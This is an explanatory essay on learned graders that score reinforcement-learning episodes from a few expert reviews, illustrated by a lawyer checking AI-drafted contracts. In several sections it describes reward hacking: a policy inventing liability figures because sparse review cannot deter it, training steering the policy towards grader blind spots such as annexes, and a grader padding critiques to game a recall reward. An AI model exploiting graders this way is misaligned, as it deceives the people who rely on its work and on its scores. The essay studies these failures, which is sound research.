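# Scoring every training episode from a few expert reviews: learned graders and how they are exploited

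## Why let a learned grader score episodes that no expert has read?

A learned grader is a program that estimates how an expert would judge a piece of work. It is trained on a small number of expert reviews. AI developers use these graders in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Every attempt needs a score, and there can be a hundred thousand attempts or more. For some tasks, a computer can score the attempts by running tests on code or comparing an answer with the known solution. Legal drafts, clinical notes and research plans cannot be checked this way, and experts have time to read only a small fraction of them, so a learned grader scores the rest.

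### How scores change a model

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final output or action. The model being trained is called the policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from everything the agent has seen and done so far to a probability distribution over its next action. For a language model, the next action is usually the next fragment of text. The score is a single number called the reward.

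Because the policy is a matter of probabilities, the same prompt yields a different episode each time, and a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works by comparing them. *SpecRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write machine-checkable descriptions of what a program should do, gives the recipe. The algorithm samples a group of responses to one prompt and scores them all. From each score it subtracts the group's average, then divides by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread). The result is the response's advantage:

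advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Say four responses score 8, 6, 6 and 4. Their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the first becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the middle two have no effect. If all four had scored 6, all the advantages would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents an open model for mathematics and search, filters out such groups during training and samples replacements.

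The update uses only the rewards that some scorer gave to episodes the policy produced, so a penalty that an expert would have imposed if she had read an episode has no effect on the parameters. A driver may slow down after passing a sign about speed cameras, even if he has never paid a fine, but the update has no equivalent of that sign. A language model has probably read about audits, and it may even write in its reasoning that someone could check the work. Whether that habit survives training still depends on how the episodes containing it score.

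### A lawyer and 100,000 contracts

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) mentions a lawyer's verification of a legal brief as an example of a reward that is expensive to evaluate. A similar case is an agent that drafts commercial contracts from a client's instructions and a file of documents, with a lawyer who needs 20 minutes to check each draft. Checking all 100,000 drafts from a training run would take her about 33,000 hours, or some 17 years of full-time work. If she reads only a random 1% of them, she needs about 330 hours, or eight weeks.

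By current standards, 100,000 drafts is a modest number. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, describes a run with 32 questions per training step and 16 outputs per question, or 512 episodes a step. At that rate, 100,000 drafts would last 195 steps. The larger of the two settings in *ZGCM-1* uses up to 3,072 episodes a step and could go through the same number of drafts in 33 steps. The lawyer would then have to read for more than a thousand hours between updates.

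Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, did train models with an expert's score on every episode. They could do this because a much stronger language model, a version of Claude Opus, stood in for the human expert. One model that wrote short stories and another that planned experiments in AI alignment research both improved strongly over runs of up to roughly 100,000 samples. Ye and Benton treat the result as an upper benchmark and say that training this way is not practical. They also distinguish the problem from a better-known one, in which the work is too difficult for any human to judge. The lawyer here can judge any contract she is given, but she doesn't have time to judge them all.

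Reviewing early and storing the results does not help much either. As the policy changes, its drafts have different faults, so by the fifth week the reviews from the first are less useful for judging them.

If the firm trained only on the thousand reviewed drafts, it would have enough for about two steps of 512. Scattered reviews also work poorly with an algorithm that compares drafts within a group. At a review rate of 1%, only about one in 90 groups of 16 contains at least two reviewed drafts to compare. The lawyer could read whole groups instead, but would then cover only 62 of the 6,250 groups.

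### What a 1% chance of review deters

The firm might instead score every draft with a crude program and rely on the lawyer to punish the abuses she finds. Suppose the program awards points for completeness, with every section present and no blanks. It cannot check whether a number in the contract came from the client's file. When the file gives no cap on liability, the agent can leave a marked blank or make up a figure, and the made-up figure earns one more point. The lawyer recognises an invented figure whenever she reads one, and takes off ten points.

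Write g for what the violation gains, F for the penalty and a for the review rate. An invented figure brings in g every time and costs F in a share a of cases, so on average it is worth g − aF. The violation pays whenever

aF < g

With a = 0.01, F = 10 and g = 1, the expected penalty is 0.1 and the net gain is 0.9. Out of a hundred drafts with an invented figure, 99 gain a point and one loses nine. Training therefore makes invented figures more common, even though the lawyer has punished every case she saw. If she overlooked half the invented figures in the drafts she read, the expected penalty would fall to 0.05.

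The enforcement gap is the range of violations that still benefit the agent on average under these conditions. In the example, the reviews deter only violations that gain the agent less than a tenth of a point, so any that gain more fall into the gap. Tax authorities face the same problem because they can audit only a small share of returns. However, the prospect of an audit can deter a taxpayer who has never had one, while the policy's update rule responds only to penalties applied during training.

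In theory, the firm can fix this in two ways. It can raise the review rate above 10%, which means reviewing more than 10,000 drafts and takes more than 3,300 hours. Or it can raise the penalty above 100 points, which takes no extra time from the lawyer and so looks like the better option.

A large penalty may not work, because the inequality assumes that the update uses raw rewards, and GRPO rescales them. Suppose eight drafts in a group of 16 contain an invented figure. At a review rate of 1%, there is a 92% chance that the lawyer reads none of those eight, and each then has an advantage of +1. If she catches one, a penalty of 10 lowers its advantage to about −3.8. No penalty can lower it below about −3.9, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Groups where she catches nobody are so much more common that training keeps reinforcing invention,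 however large the penalty. Without the division, a penalty above 100 would discourage invention on average. But the penalty would arrive as one very large correction per hundred violations, and if the lawyer misread a sound draft, that correction would discourage the wrong behaviour.

### The proposal and its history

That leaves the review rate, or something that can do the work of a higher one. The proposal has three steps:

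1. Experts review some of the episodes.
2. Developers fit a grader to those reviews.
3. The grader scores all the other episodes, and its scores serve as rewards.

Dandapanthula and colleagues study a version that starts from an existing judge, such as a language model with grading instructions. They recalibrate the judge with expert labels on a few outputs before optimising the policy against it. Ye and Benton repeat the cycle several times, each time collecting fresh expert feedback on the policy's latest outputs and updating the grader. With Claude Opus again standing in for the expert, their best graders matched the result of full expert scoring with a tenth of the reviews on the research-planning task and a third on the short stories. Even a tenth of 100,000 contracts is 10,000, ten times what the lawyer can read in her eight weeks.

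The idea goes back a decade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of open research problems, illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. The robot's owners care about how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that after every training episode, so training has to rely on signs that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The paper treats this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. The baseline is to ignore the unlabelled episodes, which makes learning very slow. The aim is to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if every episode were labelled. The first approach the paper lists is to train a model to predict the reward and use its estimates on the unlabelled episodes, allowing for their lower reliability.

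That discussion draws heavily on an informal essay by Paul Christiano, one of the paper's authors. Suppose that producing an episode costs one unit and an expert review costs 1,000. A method that uses N episodes and L reviews then costs N + 1000L. Drafting 100,000 contracts and reviewing every one would cost 100.1 million units, while drafting the same number and reviewing only 1,000 would cost 1.1 million. Even a method that needed a million drafts and 1,000 reviews would cost only 2 million. At these prices, it is worth using more computation to reduce the number of expert reviews, which a learned grader makes possible.

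In another informal essay, Christiano suggested training an evaluator alongside the system it evaluates, with the evaluator learning to predict human ratings. He left open whether it should give absolute scores or rank several answers. An advantage of ranking is that the standard can rise as the answers improve.

A working version came a year later. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of an agent playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. A neural network learned a reward function from their answers while the agent trained on the predicted rewards. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and most tasks needed between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time. This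 was strong evidence that a policy can learn from rewards that no human assigned, but weaker evidence that the method would work for contracts. A comparison took three to five seconds and no expertise, whereas the lawyer's check takes about 300 times as long. In the time the contractors spent on hundreds or thousands of comparisons, she could complete only a handful of checks.

In 2018, Leike and colleagues turned the approach into a research agenda called reward modelling. A reward model learns what the user wants, and reinforcement learning trains an agent to achieve it. One advantage they list is that the user doesn't have to give feedback on every interaction, which would be impractical because these algorithms need so much experience.

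The agenda rests on two assumptions. The first is that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it, which seems safe for a contract that takes a day to draft and 20 minutes to check. The agenda depends much more on the second, that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. With unlimited reviews, as Leike and colleagues observe, even a lookup table would do. With only a thousand, success depends on how the grader scores drafts unlike those the lawyer has read. Leike and colleagues also ask whether anyone can keep the agent from finding loopholes in the reward model, and call this "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

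*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is more hopeful. It argues that an agent whose real reward is reliable but rare has a reason to make its work easy to assess, because it benefits from any easily obtained evidence of how well it is doing. A robot that swept a mess under the rug would make that evidence less accurate and gain nothing. But this holds only while the agent is still optimizing the real reward. If the grader's score is itself the reward, the robot loses nothing by leaving a mess that the grader cannot detect.

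Suppose a grader reads all 100,000 contract drafts and catches 60% of the invented figures, with the same ten-point penalty. The expected penalty for inventing a figure rises from 0.1 to about 6 points, far above the gain of 1. That would close the enforcement gap if the grader were equally reliable throughout a contract, but 60% is an average. The grader may catch nearly every invented figure in the body and hardly any in the annexes. The expected penalty would then be close to ten points in the body but still 0.1 in an annex, as it was when the lawyer worked alone. Training favours whatever scores well, so it tends to lead the policy to such grader errors, and the grader may only move the enforcement gap into the annexes.

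## How do a few expert verdicts become a grader for every episode, and how few are enough?

Suppose the lawyer has now read 1,000 of the 100,000 drafts. The firm has to turn her opinions into numbers, fit a grader to them, test it on reviewed drafts left out of the fitting, and decide how high a draft must score to pass. Researchers have built graders this way from as few as 16 labelled episodes and as many as 175,000 labelled comparisons. In some of these experiments, the labels came from a simulator instead of human reviewers.

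### From a verdict to a loss

The lawyer can mark a draft pass or fail, score it out of ten, pick the better of two drafts, or write a critique. For each kind of label, the developers need a loss, a number that measures how badly the grader's predictions fit the labels. Training adjusts the grader's parameters to reduce the loss.

With pass-or-fail labels, the grader outputs a probability p that the lawyer would pass the draft. Write y = 1 if she passed it and y = 0 if she failed it. The cross-entropy loss is

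loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the grader gives p = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 if the expert passed the draft and 2.30 if she failed it. Because the loss is so high for confident errors, training pulls p towards the share of similar drafts that she passes. These labels suit work with a clear standard of correctness, such as mathematical proofs, for which researchers have trained a checker.

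For scores out of ten, the usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted score and the expert's. This treats her scale as fixed, but a draft that earned a 7 in the first week may earn only a 6 in the fifth, once she has seen better ones.

Comparisons avoid that problem, since she only has to say which draft is better. The standard loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. The grader gives each draft a score r, and the gap between two scores determines the probability that she prefers one draft to the other:

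P(A beats B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)]

loss = −log P(the draft she preferred beats the other)

A score gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that the higher-scoring draft wins. The loss is 0.13 if she prefers that draft and 2.13 if she prefers the other. Chess ratings similarly convert the difference between two players' ratings into the odds of a win. If she ranks four drafts of the same contract, 80 minutes of reading yields six comparisons, though they are not independent.

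This model depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. That is harmless in GRPO, which subtracts the group average anyway. However, no particular score therefore separates acceptable contracts from unacceptable ones, and the better of two bad drafts still wins its comparison. To find that threshold, the firm also needs some pass-or-fail labels.

Christiano and colleagues, whose contractors compared short clips of games and simulated robots, adjusted this loss in two ways. They counted a tie as half a win for each clip, and they assumed that a contractor answered at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. The second adjustment caps the loss on a single comparison at about 3, so one mistaken answer can't dominate the training.

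The main reason for using comparisons was that people gave them more consistently than scores. But even when a program supplied perfectly consistent labels of both kinds, a grader fitted to comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks than one fitted to scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

A critique provides the most information, since the lawyer can name the invented figure and the clause where it appears, but there is no obvious loss function for training on critiques. Developers can train a grader to imitate the lawyer's critiques word for word, or they can let it write its own and reward it for raising the same points she did.

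### Testing the grader and setting the pass mark

A large model can memorise 1,000 labels, so a good fit to them is little evidence that it will grade new drafts well. The firm might fit the grader to 800 of the reviewed drafts and test it on the other 200. Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the comparisons for each of their graders. They also penalised large parameters to discourage memorising, and tuned the penalty so that the loss on the held-out comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest.

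The firm can also use the held-out drafts to check whether the grader is calibrated, meaning, for example, that drafts scored 0.8 pass 80% of the time. It can group the drafts by score and count how many the lawyer passed in each group. If drafts scored around 0.9 pass only 70% of the time, the firm can correct the scores with a simple mapping from 0.9 to 0.7.

Next comes the pass mark. A higher mark means fewer false acceptances (bad drafts that the grader passes) and more false alarms (good drafts that it rejects). Say 40 of the 200 held-out drafts are bad. At a mark of 0.5, the grader might pass 12 of the 40 and reject five of the 160 good ones. At 0.9, it might pass only four bad drafts but reject 40 good ones. If the scores are calibrated, the firm can work out the right mark from what each error costs. Let a false acceptance cost C times as much as a false alarm. Passing a draft then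 costs (1 − p)C on average and rejecting it costs p, so the grader should pass the draft only when

p > C / (C + 1)

If a bad contract does nine times as much harm as a needless rejection, the mark is 0.9.

Two hundred drafts give only a rough estimate of these error rates. Four false acceptances out of 40 is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 24%.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a grader when one verdict is rare. If 98% of drafts are sound, a grader that passes everything is 98% accurate but misses every flawed draft. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, ran into this problem when they trained graders to recognise when a simulated robot arm had completed its task. Neither accuracy nor recall (the share of real successes that a grader finds) helped them choose between graders. They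 relied on precision (the share of predicted successes that are real) and on measures that combine precision with recall.

The firm could also skip the pass mark and use the score itself as the reward. This preserves the difference between a draft scoring 0.91 and one scoring 0.99, which a pass mark discards. It also avoids groups in which GRPO learns nothing because every draft passes.

### What the labels change

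Graders differ in what the labels can change. A scalar reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a large body of text. Developers replace its final layer, which predicts the next fragment of text, with one that outputs a single number. Training on the labels can then adjust parameters throughout the model. The resulting grader runs quickly but gives the lawyer no reasons to check.

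A classifier is similar, except that it outputs the probability of a category such as "contains an invented figure". The version that takes the least compute is an activation probe, which leaves the language model unchanged. While the model processes a draft, it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. Training on the labels sets only those weights, perhaps 4,000 of them, compared with billions of parameters in the whole model. This makes a probe easy to fit, but it can detect only what a weighted sum of activations can express. If the activations contain no information about whether a figure matches the client's file, the probe can't detect a mismatch.

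A prompted judge is an ordinary language model with a rubric, a written list of grading instructions. Developers use the expert's labels to revise the rubric. A developer compares the judge's verdicts with the lawyer's and notices, say, that the judge accepts invented figures in the annexes. She adds an instruction to check every number in an annex against the file, then tests the new rubric on held-out cases. Researchers have tried this kind of repair on clinical notes. A handful of cases can be enough to suggest a new rule, and the lawyer can read the revised rubric. But the method fixes only faults that someone can describe and the model can detect.

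A generative grader writes a critique, then gives a verdict. Training it on labels can change how it reasons about a draft, which may help it find faults that take several steps to find. Developers often train such graders by reinforcement learning and reward them only when the verdict is right. But a grader choosing between two responses is right half the time by guessing, so it can be rewarded even when its critique is flawed. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several models' critiques with critiques that people had written of the same responses. When the models chose the right response, their critiques were still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised grader. In mathematics, where a correct answer is hard to reach by luck, correct answers with faulty reasoning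 were very rare.

These percentages depend on Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements of whether each critique matched the human one. The model was right on 92% of the 49 cases that the researchers had labelled by hand. Its errors could shift the rates of 26% to 44%, but not enough to account for them.

On their benchmarks, scalar models did better than generative models at around 8 billion parameters, but generative models improved more with size. The scalar models came from different developers and had different training data, so this comparison is weak evidence about the two designs.

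### Pseudo-labels

All these graders learn only from reviewed drafts, and the firm has 99,000 others. One way to use them is to let the grader label them itself. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, applied this old idea to graders for language models. They first trained a grader on a labelled fraction of the data, and then repeated three steps:

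1. The grader predicts the better response in every unlabelled pair.
2. The developers keep the predictions that have a probability of at least 0.8 and treat them as labels. These are the pseudo-labels.
3. They train the grader again on the real labels and the pseudo-labels together.

They used about 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets, labeled partly by people and partly by language models. The table shows the graders' average accuracy on RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 comparisons with known answers.

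| Starting model | Share of labels used | Before training | Real labels alone | With three rounds of pseudo-labels | All the real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 1/4 | 48.3% | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 1/16 | 52.0% | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

The larger model came within about two points of full supervision with a sixteenth of the labels. He and colleagues also used two versions of the smaller grader to train another model. The version with pseudo-labels gave the better result, 2.29 against 1.76 on a ten-point scale with GPT-4 as the judge. Still, a sixteenth of the labels is about 44,000 comparisons, far more than the lawyer could make.

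The method's weakness is that it can't distinguish the grader's confident errors from its confident correct verdicts. Suppose the lawyer's sample contained few drafts with invented figures in their annexes, so the grader gives such drafts a 90% chance of passing. They clear the threshold and enter the training set with the label "pass", and the next version of the grader scores them higher still. The threshold removes only cases where the grader is unsure, and no new evidence comes in that could correct the confident errors.

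He and colleagues acknowledge that errors could spread in this way if the first grader is poor, but argue that the threshold substantially reduces the risk. In their favour, the smaller grader became better calibrated over the three rounds, so its extra confidence was mostly justified. However, they also trained a small existing reward model on pseudo-labels alone. Its average score rose from 58% to 70%, but its score on a set of deliberately difficult chat comparisons fell from 53% to 43%, which is worse than chance. They attribute such drops to opposite length biases in the easy and difficult comparisons. The Gemma grader also did badly on the difficult set, but it scored only 37.5% there even when trained on all the real labels, so pseudo-labels were not the main cause.

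Konyushkova and colleagues tried a partial remedy with the robot arm. They split the recorded episodes into two halves and trained a grader on each. Each grader then labelled the other half, and a new pair of graders was trained on those labels, which prevents a grader from memorising its own guesses. The best results changed little from round to round, but the weaker settings caught up, so picking exactly the right grader mattered less. If both graders made the same mistakes, their labels would still reinforce them.

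### Human critiques for some pairs, scores for all

Wang and colleagues lacked human critiques for most of their data. They had 36,255 pairs of responses with both a preference label and a human critique, and almost 128,000 with only a preference label. The model they were training was itself a generative grader, so an episode here is a critique followed by a verdict.

For pairs with a human critique, they asked a small language model, GPT-5 mini, to extract the main points from both critiques and measure the overlap. The measure, called F1, combines precision (the share of the grader's points that match the human's) with recall (the share of the human's points that the grader found). An earlier version used recall alone, and the grader learned to list as many objections as it could. A grader that chose the wrong response received a reward of 0. If it chose the right one, the reward was

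reward = 1 + λ × (1 if F1 exceeds 0.5, otherwise 0)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

A second model, MetaRM, scores the remaining pairs. It takes a question, two responses and a critique, and predicts the reward that comparison with a human critique would give. Its loss is the squared error on the pairs where that reward is known. At each step, the grader in training writes new critiques for both sets of pairs. MetaRM first trains on the critiques that can be compared with a human one, then scores the others.

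In a test with half of the human critiques withheld, this came close to using all of them. The researchers tried it on two models and report average scores over seven benchmarks:

- With no MetaRM, so that half the pairs earned a reward for the verdict alone, the scores were 53.5% and 61.7%.
- With a MetaRM that stayed fixed after its initial training, they were 54.9% and 62.7%.
- With a MetaRM that kept learning, they were 55.5% and 63.6%.

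The fixed version started out about as accurate as the updated one, but became less accurate as the critiques changed during training. Updating too fast and rounding MetaRM's output to 0 or 1 also did harm.

MetaRM was used alongside a real preference label for every pair. When the researchers removed that label from the reward, one model improved slightly, to 55.8%, but the other dropped to 61.4% and fell from 52% to 36% on one benchmark. The firm could see a similar drop, because its unreviewed drafts have no labels of any kind.

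In the full-scale run, human critiques and MetaRM together improved a grader with 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 64.8% with the critique reward and 61.6% without it. However, the seven benchmark scores they list for the better grader average 63.4%, which makes the gain about 1.8 points rather than 3.2. People wrote the critiques, but GPT-5 mini converted them into numbers, and its output matched hand labels in 86% of 49 test cases.

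A single number also discards most of what a critique contains. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, try to keep more of it by learning rubrics. They used 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with preference labels only. A large language model turned each human critique into a list of key points, and a smaller model learned to write such a list for any new pair. A checker then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the grader's critique. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect, the score is

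score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

so a false statement costs more than an omission. A critique that gets three points right, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67.

The rubric writer keeps learning from pairs that have no human critique. It is rewarded when its rubric scores critiques that led to the right verdict higher than those that led to the wrong one. If the grader gets every verdict on a pair wrong, it tries again with the marked rubric as a hint, which doesn't reveal the right answer. Li and colleagues report consistent gains over earlier methods, including the one with MetaRM. For contracts, this method would give the firm a rubric for each draft, based on the lawyer's comments. But it would still need a preference or a verdict for every draft, which she has no time to give.

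### Agreement with labelled cases instead of a grader

Developers can do without a grader on some tasks. If a mathematics problem has no answer key, the policy can attempt it many times, and training can reward the most common answer. This works as long as that answer is right. If it is wrong, training makes it even more common, and the policy ends up confidently mistaken. Pseudo-labels can reinforce errors in the same way, but here the errors go directly into the policy.

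Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, use a small set of problems with answer keys to decide which majorities to trust. The method has four steps:

1. For each labelled problem, record the share of correct attempts in every pass through the data. Over time this gives a trajectory such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6.
2. For each unlabelled problem, record the share of attempts that agree with the majority.
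3. Compare each unlabelled trajectory with the average trajectory of the trusted problems, using cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers have the same shape.
4. After a warm-up on labelled problems only, train on the labelled problems and on the unlabelled ones whose trajectories match best.

If the trusted average is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, a problem with values 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 has a similarity of 0.997. One that stays at 0.9 gets 0.926, and one that falls from 0.6 to 0.2 gets 0.714. A wrong majority could grow as steadily as a right one, and the method could not then distinguish them. In practice, though, accuracy was more than 40 points higher on the best-matching tenth of the unlabelled problems than on the worst-matching tenth.

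With 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems, the trained model averaged 42.6% on a set of mathematics benchmarks. Training on the 1,000 labelled problems alone gave 39.4%, and training with labels for all 4,000 gave 43.1%. Most of the gain came from the selection, since adding unlabelled problems without it raised the score by at most 0.6 points. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, the average was 45.6%, against 45.5% for a model trained on 45,000 labels. According to the abstract, the method wins on every benchmark, but in the paper's results it scores below full supervision on two competition sets, AIME 2024 (24.3% against 25.1%) and AMC (60% against 62%).

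The labels here were answer keys, and no human reviewed any attempts. One key can check any number of attempts at its problem, while the lawyer's review covers a single draft. Majority voting also works only when separate attempts can produce the same answer, which may happen with 16 attempts at an equation but won't with 16 drafts of a contract.

### How few labels were enough

The best evidence that a few hundred human labels can be enough comes from the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues. On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forwards, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the tasks' true reward. Contractors made the comparisons for six of the tasks, and one of the researchers made them for the other two. The experiments also tested synthetic comparisons, which a program generated from the true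 reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. They were more efficient on one task, because the instructions told people to favour a robot that stood upright, which helped it learn.

For each of seven Atari games, an agent learned from 5,500 human comparisons, with mixed results. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the real score, because people gave it credit for nearly overtaking another car. In Qbert, it never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons they made themselves in under an hour. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so luck may have played a part.

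These labels were far cheaper than the lawyer's. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing in the same run.

Christiano and colleagues also tested which parts of their method mattered, using only synthetic labels. Normally they trained three graders, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and sent the pairs on which the graders' predictions differed most for labelling, but choosing pairs at random sometimes worked better. Gathering all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout had a much clearer effect. The grader captured only part of the true reward, and the agent behaved strangely. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally forever. That version had 5,000 labels and the full method had 5,500, so the timing of the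 labels mattered far more than the number.

The 2020 robot-arm study by Konyushkova and colleagues used the fewest labels. For each of four tasks, such as stacking a banana or putting an object into a box, they had about 4,000 recorded episodes to train a grader on. In one version, they labelled every moment of 16 to 47 successful episodes and treated everything else as failure, although some of the other episodes had also succeeded. Policies trained with this grader performed almost as well as those trained on the true reward, and using eight times as many labels made little difference. In another version, they marked 181 to 371 whole episodes as successful, without saying when the success occurred, and the policies did about as well. So a few episodes labelled moment by moment could replace many labelled only as a whole.

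There are three reasons not to expect the same result from 16 contracts. The simulator supplied the labels, so they contained no human error. The researchers also labelled another 59 to 101 episodes per task to choose between graders, for a total of between 95 and 117. And the policy learned entirely from recorded episodes, so it could not try new behaviour and discover what the grader would wrongly reward. Even under these conditions, the result depended heavily on the training algorithm. With a learned grader, one algorithm did well on all four tasks, while another failed to learn any useful policy, although it had succeeded on at least two of them with the true reward.

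The language-model graders needed far more. The smallest set of human critiques was the 12,000 in *EnGRICH*, and Ye and Benton, with Claude Opus as the expert, needed about 10,000 of 100,000 episodes even on their easier task. The lawyer's thousand reviews would also have to cover testing, and they may contain very few examples of the fault that matters most. If 2% of drafts have an invented figure in an annex, a random thousand includes about 20 such drafts. If the firm holds back 200 of the thousand for testing, that leaves about 16 examples for training the grader and about four for testing it.

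## Which episodes should the experts review?

If the lawyer reads a random thousand drafts, she spends most of her eight weeks on drafts that the grader could have judged without her. Active selection is meant to make better use of those hours. A program ranks the unreviewed drafts by some rule, and she reads the ones at the top. The ranking takes none of her time, since it usually relies on a grader the firm has already fitted to earlier reviews.

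Random selection is the baseline. It doesn't depend on the grader, so it works just as well when the grader is bad. It also keeps the sample representative: if the expert fails 5% of randomly chosen drafts, about 5% of all drafts are bad. A sample picked for difficulty would overstate that share unless the firm corrected for each draft's chance of selection. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) reports that choosing those chances well gives equally precise estimates with 25–31% fewer expert labels than random selection. If the firm doesn't make this correction, it should choose the 200 drafts held back for testing at random.

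### Uncertainty that a review can reduce

The obvious alternative is to send her the drafts on which the grader is least certain. The simplest way is to pick drafts with a pass probability close to 0.5, but such a probability can have two quite different causes.

The grader may be uncertain because it has had too few examples. Suppose the reviews so far include only two software licences, and the lawyer passed one of them. Ten more reviews of software licences would probably move the grader's estimates towards 0 or 1. This is reducible uncertainty, which the technical literature calls epistemic uncertainty.

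The other possibility is that experts themselves disagree. Suppose half of all competent lawyers accept a promise to use "reasonable efforts" and the other half send it back. Then 0.5 is the correct prediction for such a draft. Another 20-minute review barely improves the grader, because the uncertainty is irreducible, or aleatoric. When only one lawyer reviews the drafts, this uncertainty appears as verdicts that vary from day to day.

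*Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, points out that the boundary between the two depends on the definitions and the type of model. For example, if lawyers' views on "reasonable efforts" depend on the client's industry, a grader could predict them from the client's file but not from the draft alone.

To find episodes whose scores the existing reviews don't determine, developers can fit an ensemble of graders to the same reviews, each from a different random starting point. The graders should agree when the reviews are enough to determine a score, even if they all give 0.5, and are more likely to differ when the reviews aren't enough. Christiano and colleagues used this kind of disagreement to choose clips for human review, with mixed results.

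A related rule picks the draft with the largest expected information gain. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) named it BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. It uses entropy, which measures in bits how open a yes-or-no question is:

entropy(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. With an ensemble, developers can estimate the gain from a review as

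information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

According to *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), the gain is largest when the model's overall prediction is uncertain but each hypothesis makes a confident prediction. If two graders both give a draft 0.5, both terms are 1 and the gain is 0. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.15, the terms are 0.993 and 0.448, and the gain is 0.545 bits. The lawyer's verdict would then show which grader was wrong.

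These calculations assume that some grader in the family could match the lawyer's judgement. If none could, the reviews that look most informative may not be. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) notes that this mismatch can make active selection less effective.

### Ten drafts, three reviews

Suppose two graders have scored ten drafts, and the lawyer has time to read three. Drafts 6 and 7 contain the disputed promise of reasonable efforts, drafts 5 and 8 are software licences, and draft 1 has an invented liability cap in an annex. The last three columns rank the drafts under three rules.

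| Draft | Grader A | Grader B | Average | Information gain (bits) | Rank: average nearest 0.5 | Rank: information gain | Rank: highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.002 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.021 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.047 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.545 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
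| 6 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | under 0.001 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.007 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.296 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.039 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 9 | 7 | 10 |

If she reviews the drafts with averages near 0.5, she gets drafts 6, 7 and 5, and two of her three reviews go to a clause that lawyers will keep arguing about. Information gain picks drafts 5, 8 and 4, which include both software licences. The highest-score rule picks drafts 1, 2 and 3, and it is the only rule that selects the draft with the invented cap. The other two rules rank that draft last.

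### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested selection by uncertainty while training a policy. The reference grader was DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and no human reviewed the policy's responses. They built their learned grader on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and fitted it to 6,766 human comparisons. It reads a prompt with two responses and estimates how much better one is than the other.

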